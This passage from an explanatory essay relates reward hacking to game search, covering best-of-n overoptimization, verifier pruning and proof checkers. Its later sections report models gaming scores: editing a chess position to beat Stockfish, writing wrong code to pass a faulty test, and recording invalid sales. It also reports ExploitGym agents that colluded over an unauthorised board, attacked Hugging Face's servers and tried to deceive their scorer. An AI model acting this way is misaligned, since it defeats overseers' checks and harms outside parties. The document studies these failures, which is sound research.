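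*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of programs in which later versions improved on earlier ones. The programs had to speed up small pieces of code, and the researchers checked whether that code was still faster inside a larger program. Reward hacking fell from 55% of 38 test cases to 39% and then 32%. The researchers had designed the process to limit reward hacking, but they couldn't tell which changes to the programs had reduced it.

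In these experiments, a more skilled agent could earn more reward by doing the task properly. The traffic agent, however, had an incentive to block the ramp no matter how well it merged, because blocking gave a higher average speed.

Pan and colleagues warned that phase transitions come with little notice. *SimHack* (2026) partly addresses this problem for language models with a tool that predicts, before a training run starts, when detectable reward hacking will begin. The tool learns from reference runs, and its predictions tracked the changes in onset when the researchers varied the model's size, the learning rate or the order of the training problems. Its developers recommend it for comparing the risks of different training set-ups, not as an exact substitute for running them.

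## Language models that search for a high score from a reward model

The traffic agent had to learn through training that blocking the ramp increased its reward. A language model can run into a flaw in its reward without further training if it writes many answers to the same question and a second program picks one.

In the best-of-n method, a language model writes $n$ answers, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A reward model is usually a neural network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it predicts which answer people would prefer. Its score is the proxy reward, and the true reward is how good the answer really is.

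Best-of-n resembles a one-ply game search with $n$ possible moves, in which the reward model is the evaluation function. There is no opponent, so the program takes the response with the highest score. A chess program that searches deeper sometimes reaches checkmate, where the rules determine the result and no estimate is needed. Best-of-n has no equivalent of checkmate, so its choice depends on the reward model's estimates however large $n$ is.

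### How hard best-of-n searches

Let $u$ be an answer's place in the reward model's ranking of every answer the language model might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of $n$ answers has the probability density $nu^{n-1}$, which is increasingly concentrated near 1 as $n$ grows. Its average place is $n/(n+1)$, or 0.94 for 16 answers and 0.999 for 1,000.

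The usual measure of search strength is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers differ from the model's ordinary ones:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is 0 for one answer, about 1.8 for 16 and about 5.9 for 1,000. Once $n$ is large, every tenfold increase in $n$ adds about 2.3. Search depth in a game also grows roughly with the logarithm of the tree's size, since each extra ply multiplies the number of leaves by the branching factor. KL is therefore the closest equivalent to search depth in best-of-n. But an extra ply lets the program examine positions later in the game, while extra answers are only more attempts of the same kind.

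### A true reward that falls gradually

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as $n$ grows. Having people rate all the answers would have cost too much, so they used the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. The gold model also labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote answers, a proxy chose among them, and the gold model scored the chosen answer.

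The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and counting the average unselected answer as 0, it followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further search pulls it down. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. At twice that distance, the selected answer is no better on average than an unselected one. These are the values for $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, two numbers chosen here for illustration:

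| Answers per question | KL | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The peak is at about 150 answers. With 400 times as many, the true reward is still two-thirds of its highest value.

This gradual decline is evidence that the true reward doesn't always drop suddenly when a program searches harder for a flawed score. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, before running an experiment with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which it would not have done if the true reward had collapsed in between. In the traffic simulator, by contrast, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size.

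The two coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. Larger ones had a smaller $\beta$ and generally led to better answers. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger model gained less from selection because its ordinary answers were already better. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

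When the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning on the proxy's score, the true reward again rose and then fell smoothly. It followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$, with different coefficients, and the model moved much further from its ordinary answers, as measured by KL, before the true reward began to fall.

More recent models show a similarly regular pattern. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula relates performance to KL and the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

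In both studies the true reward was itself a model's score. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment does not capture any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want. They also warn that their trends may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

### Why the highest score becomes misleading

Picking the highest score favours answers that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Minimax has the same weakness when it carries an overrated position's score up to the root.

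Random errors alone would not make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0. An answer with a proxy score of $s$ then has an expected true reward of

$$s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, the average true value of an answer is half its score, so an answer that scores 2 is worth 1 on average. Answers with higher scores are still better on average.

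Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which could be true of ordinary answers. A search through thousands of answers would then find some that are far too long, and the reward model would rate them highest.

A simple calculation shows why the decline is gradual even if the flaw itself is abrupt. Suppose that an answer's true quality equals its place in the ranking, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless. The average true quality of the selected answer is

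$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}$$

| Answers per question | Chance that at least one is in the top 1% | Average true quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

In a chess position, a full minimax search to a given depth either includes a losing line or doesn't. Best-of-n draws its answers at random, so a larger $n$ only makes it more likely that a worthless answer is among them. The share of overrated answers probably varies between questions, which would further flatten the average across questions.

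Keeping the program short-sighted, as MONA does, would not help here, because choosing the overrated answer takes only one step.

### How many answers to generate

The decline in the true reward raises the practical question of when to stop. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good way of answering. Leaving out constant factors, and provided $n$ is large enough, the shortfall is at most

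$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $C$ measures how rare good answers are in the model's output, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, because the model is more likely to write a good answer at least once. The second term grows, because best-of-n can make a rare answer up to $n$ times as likely to reach the user, so the reward model's mistakes about rare answers matter more.

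Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss grows like the second term. They propose a method that ignores answers scoring below a cut-off and picks at random among the rest, favouring higher scores but limiting how much more likely any answer can become. Its guaranteed minimum performance doesn't fall as it draws more answers.

They compared the two methods on mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. GSM8K is a set of elementary school problems, and MATH is more advanced. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy compared with a single unselected answer:

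| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, cautious method | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing from 8,192 answers gave lower accuracy on GSM8K than taking the first one. With the strongest, the same amount of search raised accuracy by 13%. The quality of the reward model therefore mattered a great deal, as the quality of the evaluation function does in games. However, the largest reward model wasn't the best one for MATH. The cautious method prevented the loss in the worst case, but many of the other differences between the two methods are within the margin of error, which is about 1 point for GSM8K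 and 4 for MATH.

Finding the best $n$ is easier than it might be, because the true reward cannot go up and down repeatedly. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, on average, it changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If $r(u)$ is the average true reward of answers at place $u$ in the proxy's ranking, a turning point satisfies

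$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

In the example with the worthless top 1%, the solution is about 9.5, so the designer should stop at 9 or 10 answers.

A designer can also make the choice less greedy, which Khalaf and colleagues call hedging. Soft best-of-n picks answer $i$, with proxy score $r_i$, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ increases it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In one test, the proxy was accurate except among the top 5% of answers, where it ranked better ones lower. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

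They also tested proxies trained on a gold model's choices, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell, tuning $n$ or $\lambda$ found the peak. The best setting was no selection when the proxy's scores conflicted with the true reward from the start.

The tuning method needs true scores for a sample of answers at least once, so it is practical only if a slower, better judge is available to provide them.

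### When the scoring model also prunes

Best-of-n scores only finished answers. A method closer to game search scores partial answers as the model writes them and drops those that seem unpromising. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested this on the same two sets of problems in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. At each step of a solution, the language model wrote several possible next steps. A scoring model, called the verifier, rated the partial solutions, and the program kept only the best ones and generated eight continuations of each.

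The researchers compared this with repeated sampling, in which the model writes the same number of complete solutions and discards none. They counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was correct. The table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling on the MATH problems, in percentage points. The outcome verifier estimated the chance of reaching the right answer, and the step verifier judged whether each step was correct.

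| Difficulty | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

With one solution, the verifier helped at every level, but with 32, guided search was behind at all of them, even though it generated many more steps for the same number of complete solutions. It was further behind on problems harder than those in the training data.

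Guided search solved more problems as the number of solutions increased, but it improved more slowly than repeated sampling. In a separate test, giving the program more candidate steps to choose from, while keeping the number of solutions the same, did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of the failures of search with the outcome verifier to pruning. In these cases, the model had written partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer, but the verifier discarded them all at some step. In repeated sampling, no verifier discards partial solutions. KataGo's network causes a similar problem when it steers the search away from the moves that would reveal its mistake about the ring.

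### More search with an exact checker

Yu and colleagues count a problem as solved if any one of 32 solutions is correct, which assumes that something can identify the correct one. Under that assumption, an extra solution can only help. Without a reliable check, one of the 32 still has to be chosen, and if a reward model is used to choose it, the model's errors matter again.

Formal proofs come with such a check. A model writes a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker verifies that each step follows from the rules of logic, so a persuasive but invalid proof fails. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts at a proof are valid. Its chance of finding at least one valid proof in $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 15% for 16 attempts, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. The chances were the same in the example with the worthless top 1%, but there a single rare answer ruined the result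 because the reward model rated it highest, while here a single valid proof solves the problem.

The checker therefore serves the same purpose as checkmate in a chess search. More attempts help less as the chance of success approaches 100%, and don't help at all if the model can't write a valid proof, but they never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The checker only verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement it receives, so if somebody translates the original problem incorrectly, the model may prove something else.

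Tests for computer programs are usually less reliable than proof checkers, because they cover only some inputs and can contain mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. To pass every test, a model had to deliberately write code that produced the wrong answer. They also used six other settings, including a sales job in which a model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested exploited the scoring in most of the settings at least some of the time.

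### Models that go after the score directly

In best-of-n, the language model writes its answers without trying to influence the reward model. A model that can run commands on a computer has more options. In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, altered the record of the position instead of outplaying the engine. Older models did this only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

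The result supports distinguishing scores that the rules determine from scores that they don't. Deeper search is safe in a chess program partly because the program considers only legal moves, so any win it finds is one the rules allow. Once a model can edit the position, a recorded win no longer proves that it played well.

The study is less convincing as an example of deeper search. A six-ply chess program considers the same kinds of move as a four-ply program, whereas these models used an action outside the game. The reasoning models also differed from the older ones in both their training and the length of their reasoning.

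Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues separated these two factors by changing how much a model reasoned before acting, for some models from 2,480 tokens to 16,000. All six models exploited the scoring more often at the high reasoning level than at the low one, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less exploitation, and the two Claude models exploited the scoring as much or more with no reasoning.

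Training had a larger effect than longer reasoning. In four pairs of models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited the scoring 32% to 170% more often than the earlier version. If longer reasoning corresponds to deeper search, then search depth explains less of this exploitation than what training has taught the model to look for.

The chess study arguably invited the behaviour. The researchers told the models to win against an opponent they had almost no chance of beating, and left the position editable. A model could reasonably have taken the task for a hacking puzzle. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call the study a toy setting. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, put little weight on artificial demonstrations of this kind in its June progress report.

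The objection doesn't explain all the evidence. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a particular exploit, exploitation fell to almost zero in the sales setting but fell much less in the programming settings. The METR report also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them.

An incident in July 2026 is harder to dismiss as staged. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company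 that hosts AI models and data.

METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 97 had shown interest in the program that would score them. This interest was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' work was the main motive for about 30%. AI agents did the classification, and METR didn't have time to check it in detail.

Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions to check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not turned on any such check, and the flags alone would have been enough.

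Trying to find out how the scorer works is a step towards the deliberate manipulation that Gao and colleagues warned about. Their smooth curve describes a search that selects among answers, and we have no reason to expect it to hold for agents that try to change how their answers are scored. But we can't tell from the incident whether more search caused the behaviour, because nobody compared the same agents with more and less time to think.

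The objection that the behaviour was invited still has some force here. These agents were taking a hacking test, so they had been told to break into systems, and many had no honest way to succeed. However, Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. METR found that agents often recognised this in their reasoning, and that ethical doubts very rarely stopped them.
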